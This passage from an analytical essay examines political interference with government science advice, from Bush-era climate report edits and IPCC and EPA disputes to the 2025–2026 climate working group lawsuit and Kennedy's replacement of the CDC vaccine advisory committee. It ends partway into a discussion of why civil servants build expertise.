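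In a memo to the White House that February, the oil company ExxonMobil asked, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" The company also recommended keeping "Clinton/Gore proponents" out of decisions at the panel's meetings, according to CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*. The New York Times reported that a company adviser accused Watson of leaking drafts to further a "personal agenda". An environmental group published the memo on April 3, 2002. On April 19, governments voted 76 to 49 to replace Watson with Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist whom the United States supported.

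The memo shows that ExxonMobil asked for Watson's removal, but not that its request decided the vote. The vote came fourteen months later, and 75 other countries also voted for Pachauri. The head of the American delegation said the delegation was for Pachauri and not against Watson. *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (Physics Today, 2002) reports three reasons delegates gave for the American vote. It pleased India, and it let Washington claim to be supporting developing countries. The most important reason, they said, was that a panel without an American chair would carry less weight in American politics, which is unrelated to whether Watson was right.

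The White House could check whether Watson had slanted the panel's findings, because the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed them for President Bush in June 2001. The Academy concluded that the panel's view of recent warming "accurately reflects the current thinking of the scientific community". So nobody had refuted the findings before Watson lost the chair, and the new evidence supported them. The panel kept to them under his successor, Pachauri, and by 2007 it was more than 90% certain that humans had caused most of the recent warming. Pachauri himself wanted emission cuts far beyond those in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that Bush had rejected. Replacing the chair changed little, because hundreds of scientists from many countries write the panel's reports.

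### Cooney's edits

The White House had more control over reports by its own agencies. Philip Cooney, a lawyer, had worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, and had led its climate team. In 2001 he became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

A congressional investigation that began under a Republican chairman and ended under a Democratic one collected about 27,000 pages of documents. House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007) counts at least 294 edits by Cooney and his colleagues to drafts of a single document, the government's plan for climate research. By the committee's count, 181 of them exaggerated scientific uncertainty and 113 played down the human role. Most were small:

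| Scientists' draft | After the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Warming "will also affect Arctic land areas" | Warming "may also affect Arctic land areas" |
| Model runs "have demonstrated" that past changes "are consistent with" a significant human contribution | Model runs "have indicated" that they "are likely consistent with" one |
| "potentially severe impacts" | "potentially significant (positive or negative) impacts" |

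This kind of control is hard to fight because none of these sentences is false after the edit. A scientist who resigned over the word "may" would look petty, and a reader of the final version could not know that anyone had changed the text.

Cooney went further with the draft of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) first national report on the state of the environment. He deleted a sentence quoting the National Academy on how human activities were raising temperatures, and added a reference to a paper by the astronomers Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, which the American Petroleum Institute had funded. "These changes must be made," he wrote on the cover sheet. EPA staff gave their administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, three options: publish the edited text and take the blame for misrepresenting the science, fight the White House, or drop the climate section, which she did.

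Cooney told Congress that he had relied on the Academy's 2001 report, which did contain caveats, including one that natural variability might explain a significant part of the warming. But the committee found that he quoted the Academy's caveats while deleting or weakening its main conclusions. Cooney also said his edits were recommendations that the program's director was free to reject, and the director accepted about 80% of some 110 changes to another climate report. However, Cooney had asked the director to assure him that the research plan included his changes.

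Soon and Baliunas published a counterargument, a paper disputing that the 20th century was the warmest in a thousand years. Drew Shindell, a NASA climate scientist, told the committee that the two astronomers had done no original research but had collected the caveats from other people's studies and concluded that little could be known. An official who found the paper convincing could have sent it to the Academy. Cooney instead told the vice president's office that the administration would begin citing it to counter the Academy and the IPCC.

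Officials also edited testimony. In 2006 they cut the words "modern climate change is dominated by human influences" from the written statement of Thomas Karl, who ran the government's climate data center. However, not every statement that suited them came from pressure. Max Mayfield, the director of the National Hurricane Center, told senators in 2005 that natural cycles explained the recent increase in hurricanes. The committee showed that a Senate aide had been seeking such a statement, but Mayfield insisted that nobody had told him what to say, and researchers did disagree about hurricanes.

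In a survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, 150 federal climate scientists said they had personally experienced political interference in the previous five years. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so it is better evidence of the kinds of interference than of how common it was.

The wording of government science reports mattered because it could help to trigger a legal duty to regulate. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must regulate a pollutant from new cars if it judges that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. In 2003 the White House council helped to rewrite an EPA legal opinion on whether the agency could regulate greenhouse gases. When the draft quoted the Academy on human-caused warming, the council objected that the quotations were "extremely harmful to the legal case being made". The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's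 opinion in 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and in 2009 the agency issued its endangerment finding, which formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare.

### The NASA press office, 2005–2006

In December 2005 Hansen gave a prominent lecture, and his institute released figures showing record global temperatures that year. NASA's press office in Washington then ordered him to get approval for every interview, let headquarters offer another speaker instead, submit a calendar of his talks and clear everything his institute put on its website. A young political appointee turned down National Public Radio's request to interview him and left a written record of the decision. Hansen took the story to The New York Times, and NASA's administrator promptly declared his support for scientific openness.

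The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) draws on interviews with 59 witnesses. The investigators concluded that from late 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its news releases and its dealings with reporters. The appointees who ran the office said the draft releases were badly written or too technical, but the investigators found the scientists and career press officers more believable.

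The investigators found no credible evidence that senior officials at NASA or in the administration had ordered any of this. Hansen says a White House complaint about the publicity prompted it. The White House science office never granted the investigators' requests for further interviews, so nobody has established who started it.

The investigators also found that NASA had not interfered with the research itself. Scientists kept publishing in journals, and none of 287 authors surveyed at four NASA centers reported suppression of their work. Specialists could therefore still read the research, but newspaper readers learned less about it. A count of blocked press releases also leaves out what scientists never tried to say. According to ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion*, some told the investigators that they had censored themselves and others that they had given up.

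The press office had one legitimate concern, that Hansen would talk about policy on the radio. He had strong views on it, and in 2007 he urged Congress to halt new coal plants that did not capture their carbon and to put a rising price on emissions. An agency can reasonably ask an employee to keep findings and recommendations apart. But Hansen's institute also had to take down its routine update of global temperatures, which contained no policy recommendations.

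### The EPA's grant rule

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from the agency's 22 scientific advisory committees. Pruitt said this would make the committees more independent. A scientist who depends on an agency's money may hesitate to criticize it, but the EPA had long dealt with that risk by keeping grant holders out of discussions of their own grants. Federal ethics rules let even a drug company's chemist advise on standards for drug trials. Pruitt's rule did not bar employees of the companies that the EPA regulates. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) notes that the agency's grants are very competitive, so the people who win them are often the leading experts on the question at hand.

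*Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, recounts the scientists' allegation that committee members received emails asking them to confirm their grants, did so, and then learned that the EPA had removed them. The court ruled against the EPA that April. It held that the agency had "failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", which was how the rule would affect its legal duty to use good science, according to E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*. A New York court had already struck the rule down.

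EPA (2020) announced in June that it would not appeal and would return to its old policy, but said this would not change who sat on the committees at the time. The scientists had won the argument in court two and a half years after losing their seats, but they did not get them back. In March 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the agency's two main science boards and invited new applications rather than restoring the old committees.

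### Five authors in place of 400

In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the more than 400 scientists who were writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, a report Congress requires on how climate change affects the country. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then chose five people to write a different report, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). They were the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five had spent years criticizing mainstream climate science or policy. In July NASA removed the earlier national assessments from its website, according to a column in Gulf Today.

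The five authors' work, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, reached the public on July 29, 2025, when the Energy Department published it. The same day, the EPA proposed to withdraw the endangerment finding and cited the report in support.

The report accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that climate models tend to exaggerate the warming and that American records show no long-term increase in hurricanes, tornadoes, floods or droughts. It also argued that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, that warming may do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that American emission cuts would have too small a direct effect on the global climate to detect.

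Parts of this were reasonable. Critics had already discredited RCP8.5, the very high emissions scenario, and the *Asterisk* essay also finds little evidence of global trends in several kinds of disaster. But the lack of a clear trend is weak evidence when the events are rare. Only one or two hurricanes a year strike the American mainland, so a moderate change in their strength could go unnoticed for decades. The last claim, about the effect of American cuts, bears on whether regulation is worthwhile, and it could be true even if greenhouse gases were very dangerous.

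Outside scientists replied within five weeks with a review of more than 400 pages, organized by the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp. Its more than 85 contributors accused the five of citing studies selectively and misrepresenting them. For example, the report reproduced a chart from a paper by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather to suggest that models had overestimated the buildup of carbon dioxide. Hausfather objected that the paper's main finding was that past models had predicted warming well. The reviewers had volunteered to criticize the report, so their number is weak evidence against it, but anyone can check an objection like Hausfather's against the paper.

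The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which include the body that advised Bush in 2001, published their own study in September 2025. They concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger since.

In early September, just after the deadline for public comments, Wright dissolved the group that had written the government's counterargument. The group had not yet published any response to the comments.

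The administration dismissed the assessment's authors in April, before the government had published any scientific case against them, so the July report cannot be the reason for their dismissal. The report's five authors had aired their doubts long before, and the administration may well have believed them. But in that case it could have added the five to the 400 and let them argue.

### The lawsuit over the group

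On August 12, 2025, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how Wright had formed the group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory committees to have fairly balanced viewpoints, meet in public and keep open records. The government replied that the group fell under an exception for people who merely exchange facts or information. Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, rejected that argument in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025).

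After that, the government argued only that the case was moot because the group no longer existed. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* quotes Young's reply that the uncontested violations were "now established as a matter of law". In January 2026 Young ordered the government to hand over more of the group's records, including emails from private accounts, which the Environmental Defense Fund put online. The final judgment on January 30 declared that the law had applied to the group all along. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young also dropped the EPA from the case because he had seen no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law.

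Young ruled on how Wright formed the group, not on whether its report was correct. A balanced committee that met in public could have reached some of the same conclusions, but members who disagreed could have objected first.

### The end of the endangerment finding

The EPA finalized its withdrawal of the finding in February 2026. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a motion from the states, cities and environmental groups challenging the decision, which argues that the agency had by then stopped relying on the five authors. According to the motion, the EPA first used the group's report to argue that regulating cars would be "futile" because it would barely affect the climate. In the final rule, the agency made the same argument with a new analysis, whose methods and data it had never put out for comment.

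Judged by the three questions, the government did not refute the climate scientists before it sidelined them. New evidence since 2009 has mostly strengthened their case, and their claim has held up despite their dismissal and the official attempt to rebut it. The EPA has nevertheless withdrawn the finding itself. An agency can withdraw a finding on legal and practical grounds without addressing the science, and a court could agree with the EPA about the law without deciding whether the planet is warming.

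The challengers began suing within days, but the appeals court in Washington has moved slowly. In April it set deadlines only for preliminary motions (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). On July 29 most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so the EPA could redo its analysis. By mid-August, six months after the first suit, the court had set no schedule for arguments on the merits, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

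Menton, a blogger who wants the finding withdrawn, suspects the challengers of stalling until a Democratic president can reverse the decision in 2029. That is plausible, since a Supreme Court ruling for the EPA before then could limit what a later administration could do. But delay also hurts the challengers, who had asked the court to suspend the withdrawal in the meantime and had received no answer by mid-August. Chemnick (2026) reported on August 20, in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, that the administration's next step may be in difficulty as well.

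### Who politicized the science?

Roger Pielke, who described the Stealth Issue Advocate, thinks scientists helped bring this on themselves by presenting one set of policies as what the science required. The *Asterisk* essay makes a similar case, starting from a 2007 argument by the social scientists Steve Rayner and Gwyn Prins that diplomats copied the Kyoto Protocol from treaties on problems such as ozone-destroying chemicals. Industry used those chemicals in small amounts and could often replace them easily, but fossil fuels supplied about 90% of the world's energy in 1990. The public encountered climate science as the justification for this treaty system, so people who disliked the treaties had a reason to dislike the science.

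When emissions kept rising, the essay continues, advocates claimed more certainty than they had. They promoted limits such as 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide or 1.5 degrees of warming as if disaster began there, although the risk grows gradually, with no threshold at either number. They also began calculating how much likelier climate change had made a particular flood or heat wave. Friederike Otto, a leader in that field, has said that this kind of analysis was "originally suggested with the courts in mind". A defendant's lawyer could use that origin to challenge the calculations, though it doesn't make them wrong.

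In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a small group of scientists, some of them prominent in Cold War weapons and space programs, worked with industry and conservative think tanks to make settled science look unsettled. Several of them cast doubt on the dangers of tobacco smoke, then on acid rain and the ozone hole, and then on global warming. Money was part of the motive, but Oreskes and Conway think many of these scientists mainly feared government regulation.

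Documents show that doubt about climate science was organized. A 1998 plan by the American Petroleum Institute said that "victory will be achieved" when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science. In 2001 the leader of the institute's climate team went to work in the White House, where he soon began adding uncertainties to federal reports.

The timing also makes it hard to blame the scientists for most of the early episodes. The budget office rewrote Hansen's testimony in 1989, eight years before Kyoto and about two decades before the campaign for 350 parts per million. Cautious wording did not prevent political editing either. Rick Piltz, who worked in the federal climate research program, testified that the draft Cooney edited was "already quite cautiously-worded".

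But a treaty was already under discussion in 1989, and Sununu's fear of it is as consistent with Pielke's account as with any other. He disliked the remedy and doubted the problem, much like the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment who rejected a warming forecast when it came with a carbon tax. Even if scientists had avoided exaggerating, politicians would still have noticed that limiting warming meant burning less coal and oil.

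The two accounts differ most on the effect of the doubt. Hansen told Congress in 2007 that fossil fuel interests had probably confused the public more than White House interference had. The *Asterisk* essay argues that most people in surveys accept mainstream climate science and support action in general, but are not willing to pay much for it. If that is right, a perfectly informed public might still have voted down a carbon tax. Oreskes and Conway have strong evidence of who spread doubt and why, but it cannot show how people would have voted without that doubt.

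Scientists who publicly oppose a party's interference can seem to confirm that science is partisan, as the *Gulf Today* column describes. Over a weekend in May 1989, Hansen had to decide whether to take that risk. If he had not sent the fax to a Democratic senator, the Senate's record would have presented the budget office's opinions as his.

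## Replacing the advisers: public health

A government that wants different advice can replace an advisory body's members while leaving its name and legal powers intact. Insurers, schools and doctors who rely on the body may then follow its new advice as readily as they followed the old. The committee that recommends vaccines to Americans has some legal authority, unlike the five authors who replaced 400 climate scientists. The committee's members lost their seats in 2025, after five years in which many other health officials had lost their posts.

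### Health officials during the pandemic

State and county health officers can issue orders as well as advice, and in 2020 many closed businesses and required masks. The Associated Press and Kaiser Health News counted at least 181 state and local public health leaders who resigned, retired or lost their jobs between April and December of that year. By October 2021 The New York Times had counted more than 500. Some would have left anyway, since health officers change jobs often in normal times.

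In a Johns Hopkins survey of local health departments, 57% of those that replied reported harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. The researchers also found 222 officials across the country who had left their posts, 36% of them amid reports of harassment. In a CDC survey of more than 26,000 public health workers in spring 2021, 23% said they had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their work. Workers with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

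Amy Acton, Ohio's health director, resigned in June 2020. Protesters, some of them armed, had gathered outside her house, and legislators had tried to limit her power to issue orders. Mike DeWine, the Republican governor, had appointed and defended her. Acton later ran for governor as a Democrat.

By September 2021, legislators in at least 26 states had also permanently weakened the powers of health authorities, according to Kaiser Health News. Some laws limited how long emergency orders could last, and others restricted mask or quarantine orders. Legislators passed these laws without refuting the epidemiology. They did not need to, because whether one unelected doctor should be able to close every restaurant in a county for months is not a scientific question. However, most of these laws will also limit the response to the next disease, which may be deadlier.

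### Where the pandemic advice was wrong

In late February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. The shortage was a good reason to leave masks for nurses, but Adams was wrong to claim that masks did not work. On April 3 the CDC recommended face coverings for everyone, citing evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus.

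Some officials then overstated the case in the other direction. In September 2020, CDC director Robert Redfield told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine. A large randomized trial in Bangladesh later found that promoting surgical masks cut symptomatic infections by about 11%, but found no clear effect from cloth masks.

The advice on schools did more lasting damage. Closing them in March 2020 was defensible, because nobody knew how much children spread the virus. But Denmark reopened its primary schools that April without a surge in infections, and in June the American Academy of Pediatrics urged schools to plan for in-person classes in the fall. President Trump then demanded that schools reopen. Within days the academy issued a joint statement with the teachers' unions that stressed local health conditions and warned against political pressure.

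Many large school districts taught remotely well into 2021. The political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that local partisanship and the strength of teachers' unions predicted a district's choice better than the severity of the local outbreak did. On average, pupils in districts that stayed remote longer fell further behind in mathematics. Governors and school boards made most of these decisions, but in February 2021 the CDC advised against full reopening where transmission was high, which was then most of the country.

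In March 2021 Redfield's successor, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The CDC qualified this within days. She had some basis for optimism, since a CDC study of health workers had just found the vaccines about 90% effective against infection. But the original trials had measured illness, not transmission, and the Delta variant soon weakened the protection against infection. In July an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, infected hundreds of people, about three-quarters of them fully vaccinated.

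The vaccines still prevented a great many deaths, but people who had accepted a mandate because officials told them it would protect others had reason to feel misled.

Critics answered some of the pandemic advice on its merits, and new evidence undercut more of it. That gave the public a fair reason to trust these officials less by late 2021, but it does not explain the earlier departures. Acton left over the closures of spring 2020, before anyone could measure the effects of a year of remote teaching. The errors also did not concern the vaccines that children had been receiving for decades.

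### From a committee vote to a free vaccine

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the CDC since 1964. Woodward and Zorn (2026) describe the process in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, a court filing for the Trump administration. Work groups review the evidence and present it to the committee, which votes in public. The CDC's director can then adopt, change or reject the recommendation.

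By law, private insurers and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, must cover the recommended vaccines, and veterans' benefits follow the same schedule. The committee itself sets the list from which the Vaccines for Children program buys shots for about half of the country's children.

States decide which vaccines children need to attend school, and they have generally used the committee's schedule as a guide. Some state laws refer to the committee by name. Many states also let pharmacists give only the vaccines the committee recommends. In late August 2025, when the committee had not yet voted on the new COVID vaccine, the CVS pharmacy chain held the shot back or asked for a prescription in more than a dozen states.

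When a vaccine is recommended as "routine", doctors give it unless there is a reason not to. Under "shared clinical decision-making", there is no default, and the doctor and family discuss each case. Insurers have to cover both kinds, but routine status sets the standard of care and supports high uptake, according to the Arizona Public Health Association. Moving a vaccine from routine to shared decision-making can therefore lower vaccination rates, even though anyone who asks for the vaccine can still get it.

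### Seventeen dismissals

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years campaigning against vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican physician whose vote Kennedy needed for confirmation, told the Senate that Kennedy had promised to keep the CDC's vaccine advisory committee without changes. On June 9 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members.

Kennedy said that the vaccine committee, ACIP, would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", as quoted in California Insider's *Judge blocks appointees to RFK Jr.’s vaccine panel*. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts of interest for 64% of its outside advisers in 2007. But that report covered all of the agency's advisory committees, and a 2025 study in JAMA found that the share of ACIP members reporting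 a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy could have removed only the members with conflicts.

In its announcement, his department also justified the dismissals by noting that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that Trump could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. This is an open statement of the ally principle. The argument is about who chose the advisers, and it would have applied even if all their recommendations had been correct.

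Kennedy named eight replacements two days later and added more in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. The appointees included Cody Meissner, a pediatrician who had served on the committee before, and Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management who had called for the withdrawal of the mRNA COVID vaccines. Murphy (2026), the federal judge who later heard the case, found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Kennedy had skipped the rigorous screening the department had used for decades. Kennedy also called medical societies "special interest groups" and barred them from the work groups.

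### What changed

| Date | Change | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | No COVID vaccine recommendation for pregnant women or healthy children | Kennedy, without consulting the committee |
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should not contain the preservative thimerosal | New committee |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccine moves from routine to shared decision-making | New committee |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination becomes an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | New committee, 8 to 3 |
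| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccines fall from 17 to 11 | Acting CDC director, without the committee |

Kennedy's case was strongest on COVID. By 2025 most children had already been infected, and Britain and Denmark had stopped offering the vaccine to healthy children. The old committee was moving the same way. In April 2025 most members of its COVID work group favored limiting the recommendation to people at higher risk, and the full committee was due to vote in June. It might well have changed the advice for children itself and put its reasons on the record.

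Kennedy's order also covered pregnant women, for whom the case for it was much weaker. A week earlier, two of his senior officials had published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* listing pregnancy as a condition that raises the risk of severe COVID.

In September the committee also recommended against giving children under four a single shot for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, as Lee (2025) reports in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*. The earlier committee had already preferred separate shots at that age because the combined shot causes about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 toddlers who receive it as a first dose. The new members made that preference a rule, relying on evidence that was old and sound.

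The thimerosal vote revived a question scientists had already answered, whether the preservative causes autism. Manufacturers had taken thimerosal, which contains mercury, out of routine childhood vaccines by 2001 as a precaution. Autism diagnoses kept rising, and in 2004 the Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence did not support a link.

The vote on hepatitis B reversed a policy dating from 1991. About 90% of babies infected at birth develop a chronic infection, which can lead to liver cancer decades later. The new members argued that a baby whose mother tests negative faces little immediate risk. This is reasonable for an individual baby, and several European countries act on it. But some American mothers are never tested, some tests miss an infection, and a baby can catch the virus from another relative. Meissner voted against the change and said it would do harm.

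In the memo on the January cuts, the acting director cited discussions with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. Denmark recommends fewer vaccines than the United States, but Japan and Germany both recommend that all infants receive the rotavirus and hepatitis B vaccines, which the new American schedule no longer treats as routine.

Kennedy dismissed the old committee although no one had refuted its advice and no new evidence against the childhood schedule had appeared. The advice also survived, except on COVID, where the advisers themselves were reconsidering it. The measles outbreaks are a poor test of the new policy because they began in early 2025, before Kennedy had changed anything, and vaccination rates had already been falling for years.

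### The director's veto

The committee's votes take effect only when the CDC director adopts them, so a director could have blocked the new members' recommendations. Trump's nominee, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, became director on July 31, 2025, and the White House fired her on August 27.

Monarez told a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had asked her to promise to approve the vaccine advisory committee's recommendations in advance, whatever the evidence, and to dismiss senior vaccine officials without cause. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval. He said he had asked Monarez whether she was trustworthy and she had answered no. Later events fit her account better, because Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, took over as acting director and the CDC adopted the advisory committee's September and December votes.

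Monarez was an obstacle to the health secretary getting the advice he wanted. Party politics cannot explain her dismissal, since she was a Trump appointee and only Republican senators had voted to confirm her. Several of the CDC's most senior scientists resigned within hours of her removal, including its chief medical officer, Debra Houry, and the head of its immunization center, Demetre Daskalakis. Less than three weeks earlier, a gunman who blamed the COVID vaccine for his ill health had fired at the agency's headquarters and killed a police officer.

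The CDC had no permanent director for a year. The next nominee, Erica Schwartz, told senators that she "will never betray the science" and also supported Kennedy's actions, according to the Associated Press article *CDC nominee says she won't betray science — and also backs Kennedy's actions* (2026). The Senate confirmed her in the summer of 2026.

### The court case

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy, a Biden appointee, suspended 13 of the committee's 15 appointments, its disputed votes and the January schedule. He relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Energy Secretary Wright had broken with his climate group, and partly on the committee's charter, which requires expertise in immunization. The ruling was preliminary, based on Murphy's judgment that the plaintiffs were likely to win. It concerned how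 Kennedy had made the changes, not whether the vaccines were worth giving.

The government appealed only to get its members back. It did not appeal the suspension of the votes or the schedule, so the older recommendations came back into force. Woodward and Zorn argue that appointing an adviser harms nobody, because the advice binds no one until the director adopts it. They add that Murphy should have suspended only enough members to restore the balance, instead of reviewing their credentials one by one.

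Some of the appeals judges seemed open to the second argument. At the October 6 hearing, Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The lawyer for the medical groups replied that the order protected public health.

The order has hurt both sides. The committee had not met since March and had canceled two meetings, and the October meeting was also in doubt. Without a quorum, it can neither withdraw recommendations nor add them. Regulators approved the first mRNA flu vaccine in August 2026, when no committee could recommend it. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) describes decision-making as having stopped altogether.

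The ruling also came at an awkward moment for the administration, which had seemed to be turning from vaccines to healthy food before the midterm elections, as Newsday noted. In August, the president nevertheless signed an executive order that called for fewer childhood vaccines and for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. No manufacturer makes separate shots for the United States, and the order changes nothing for doctors or families, according to *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles*, an update from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

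Officials can also act without the committee. In October the health department announced plans to pay doctors for reporting possible vaccine injuries to a national database, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. Payment might reduce underreporting, but it would also raise the number of reports even if vaccines became no more dangerous, and anyone could quote the higher number as evidence of harm.

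Kennedy has changed other bodies in a similar way. The Preventive Services Task Force decides which screening tests and other preventive care insurers must cover for free. It normally meets three times a year but went a year without meeting, and Kennedy named eight new members in September 2026 (Roy, 2026, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members*). A third panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, last met in 2024, and Kennedy was looking for new members in August (Roll Call, 2026, *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee*).

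### Substitute advice

Doctors still needed a vaccine schedule, and the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own in August 2025. Kennedy called the schedule "corporate-friendly" the same day. The academy does accept donations from vaccine makers. He also warned that the 1986 vaccine injury law would not protect doctors who followed recommendations that differed from the CDC's. The main difference at the time concerned COVID vaccines, which a separate emergency program covered, but a cautious doctor might not have known that. In December his department canceled about $12 million in grants to the academy, and a federal judge ordered the department to restore them.

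More than 230 medical, public health, parent and labor groups backed the academy's schedule, according to YubaNet. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians no longer felt able to send families to the CDC for information.

States formed alliances too. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii announced theirs a week after Monarez's firing, and a group of northeastern states followed. Democrats governed nearly all of them, so the alliances risked tying vaccines to one party. But by August 11, 2026, 30 states had said they would no longer rely solely on the CDC. Only 24 states had Democratic governors, so at least a few of the 30 had Republican ones.

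The substitutes can keep the advice available, but they have only part of the committee's legal power. A state can rewrite its own school and pharmacy rules, but the academy cannot order an insurer to pay or put a vaccine on the federal purchasing list. The main insurers' association promised to cover everything the committee had recommended as of September 1, 2025, but only until the end of 2026. States can also pass laws that go against the advice. CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*, from July 2026, gives an idea of how active legislators had been on the subject.

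Parents who move to another state may now get different official advice about the same baby. If the courts or a later government restore the old kind of committee, it will have to win back doctors who no longer rely on it.

### Dissenters in office

The same realignment promoted people whom earlier officials had dismissed. In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, a health economist at Stanford, wrote the Great Barrington Declaration with the epidemiologists Martin Kulldorff and Sunetra Gupta. They proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would resume normal life and build up immunity through infection while society shielded the old and the sick.

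Four days after the Great Barrington Declaration was published, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed colleagues about "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down" of the declaration's premises. Bhattacharya and his co-authors taught at Stanford, Harvard and Oxford, so "fringe" was an attack on their standing. But Collins was also asking for a counterargument, and 80 researchers soon published one in an open letter in *The Lancet*. They replied that nobody knew how long immunity lasted and that no country could isolate all its vulnerable people while the virus spread freely among everyone else.

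Bhattacharya had not lost a government post, and he had friends in power. The day after the declaration appeared, he and his co-authors met Trump's health secretary. Bhattacharya later said that officials had pressed social media companies to suppress his views, and he joined a lawsuit over it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether officials had broken the law.

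The Great Barrington Declaration was right to oppose long school closures and to say that lockdowns did harm, which officials tended to play down. But the first vaccines arrived about two months later, so people who avoided infection that autumn could get much of their immunity from a shot instead. Bhattacharya also misjudged India, co-writing an article in January 2021 that claimed most Indians already had natural immunity and that vaccinating all of them could do great harm. A few months later, the Delta wave killed huge numbers of people there.

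This evidence changed little between 2021 and 2024, but the government did. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH by 53 votes to 47, along party lines, giving him the job once held by the man who had called him fringe. O'Neill cut the childhood schedule on the recommendation of three officials, including Bhattacharya, who also became acting director of the CDC in February 2026.

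In 2021 the CDC dropped Kulldorff from a vaccine safety group after he publicly opposed its pause of the Johnson & Johnson COVID vaccine, which he thought older people should still be able to get. On the pause, he was more in favor of vaccination than the officials who removed him. The agency lifted the pause within days. In 2025 Kennedy made Kulldorff chairman of the new ACIP.

On June 9, 2025, the day Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, NIH employees sent Bhattacharya, himself a former dissenter, a protest against cuts to research. They named it the Bethesda Declaration, after his own Great Barrington Declaration. He replied that respectful dissent was productive but that they had misunderstood some of his policies.

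## Resignations and lost staff after a change of government

The NIH employees who signed the Bethesda Declaration stayed in their jobs and complained. Other civil servants leave when a new government takes over, or stay but stop putting much effort into learning their subject. Either way, the government loses expertise, even though nobody has refuted or dismissed these civil servants. People also resign over pay, age or family, so it takes statistics to show whether politics contributed.

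### Why officials learn their subject

Much of what an official knows is useful in only one job. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) cites an agency's records system and the finer details of its policies as examples. Few private employers would pay extra for such knowledge, so officials who spend years acquiring it need some reward from the job itself.

Their model divides officials into zealots, who care about policy, and slackers, who care only about pay. The legislature cannot tell them apart, and it pays experienced officials less than they could earn elsewhere. But it can offer discretion, the freedom to choose among policies. Slackers don't value discretion, so they never study the subject and soon leave for better pay. Zealots will study it only if they expect to keep the job and have a real say.

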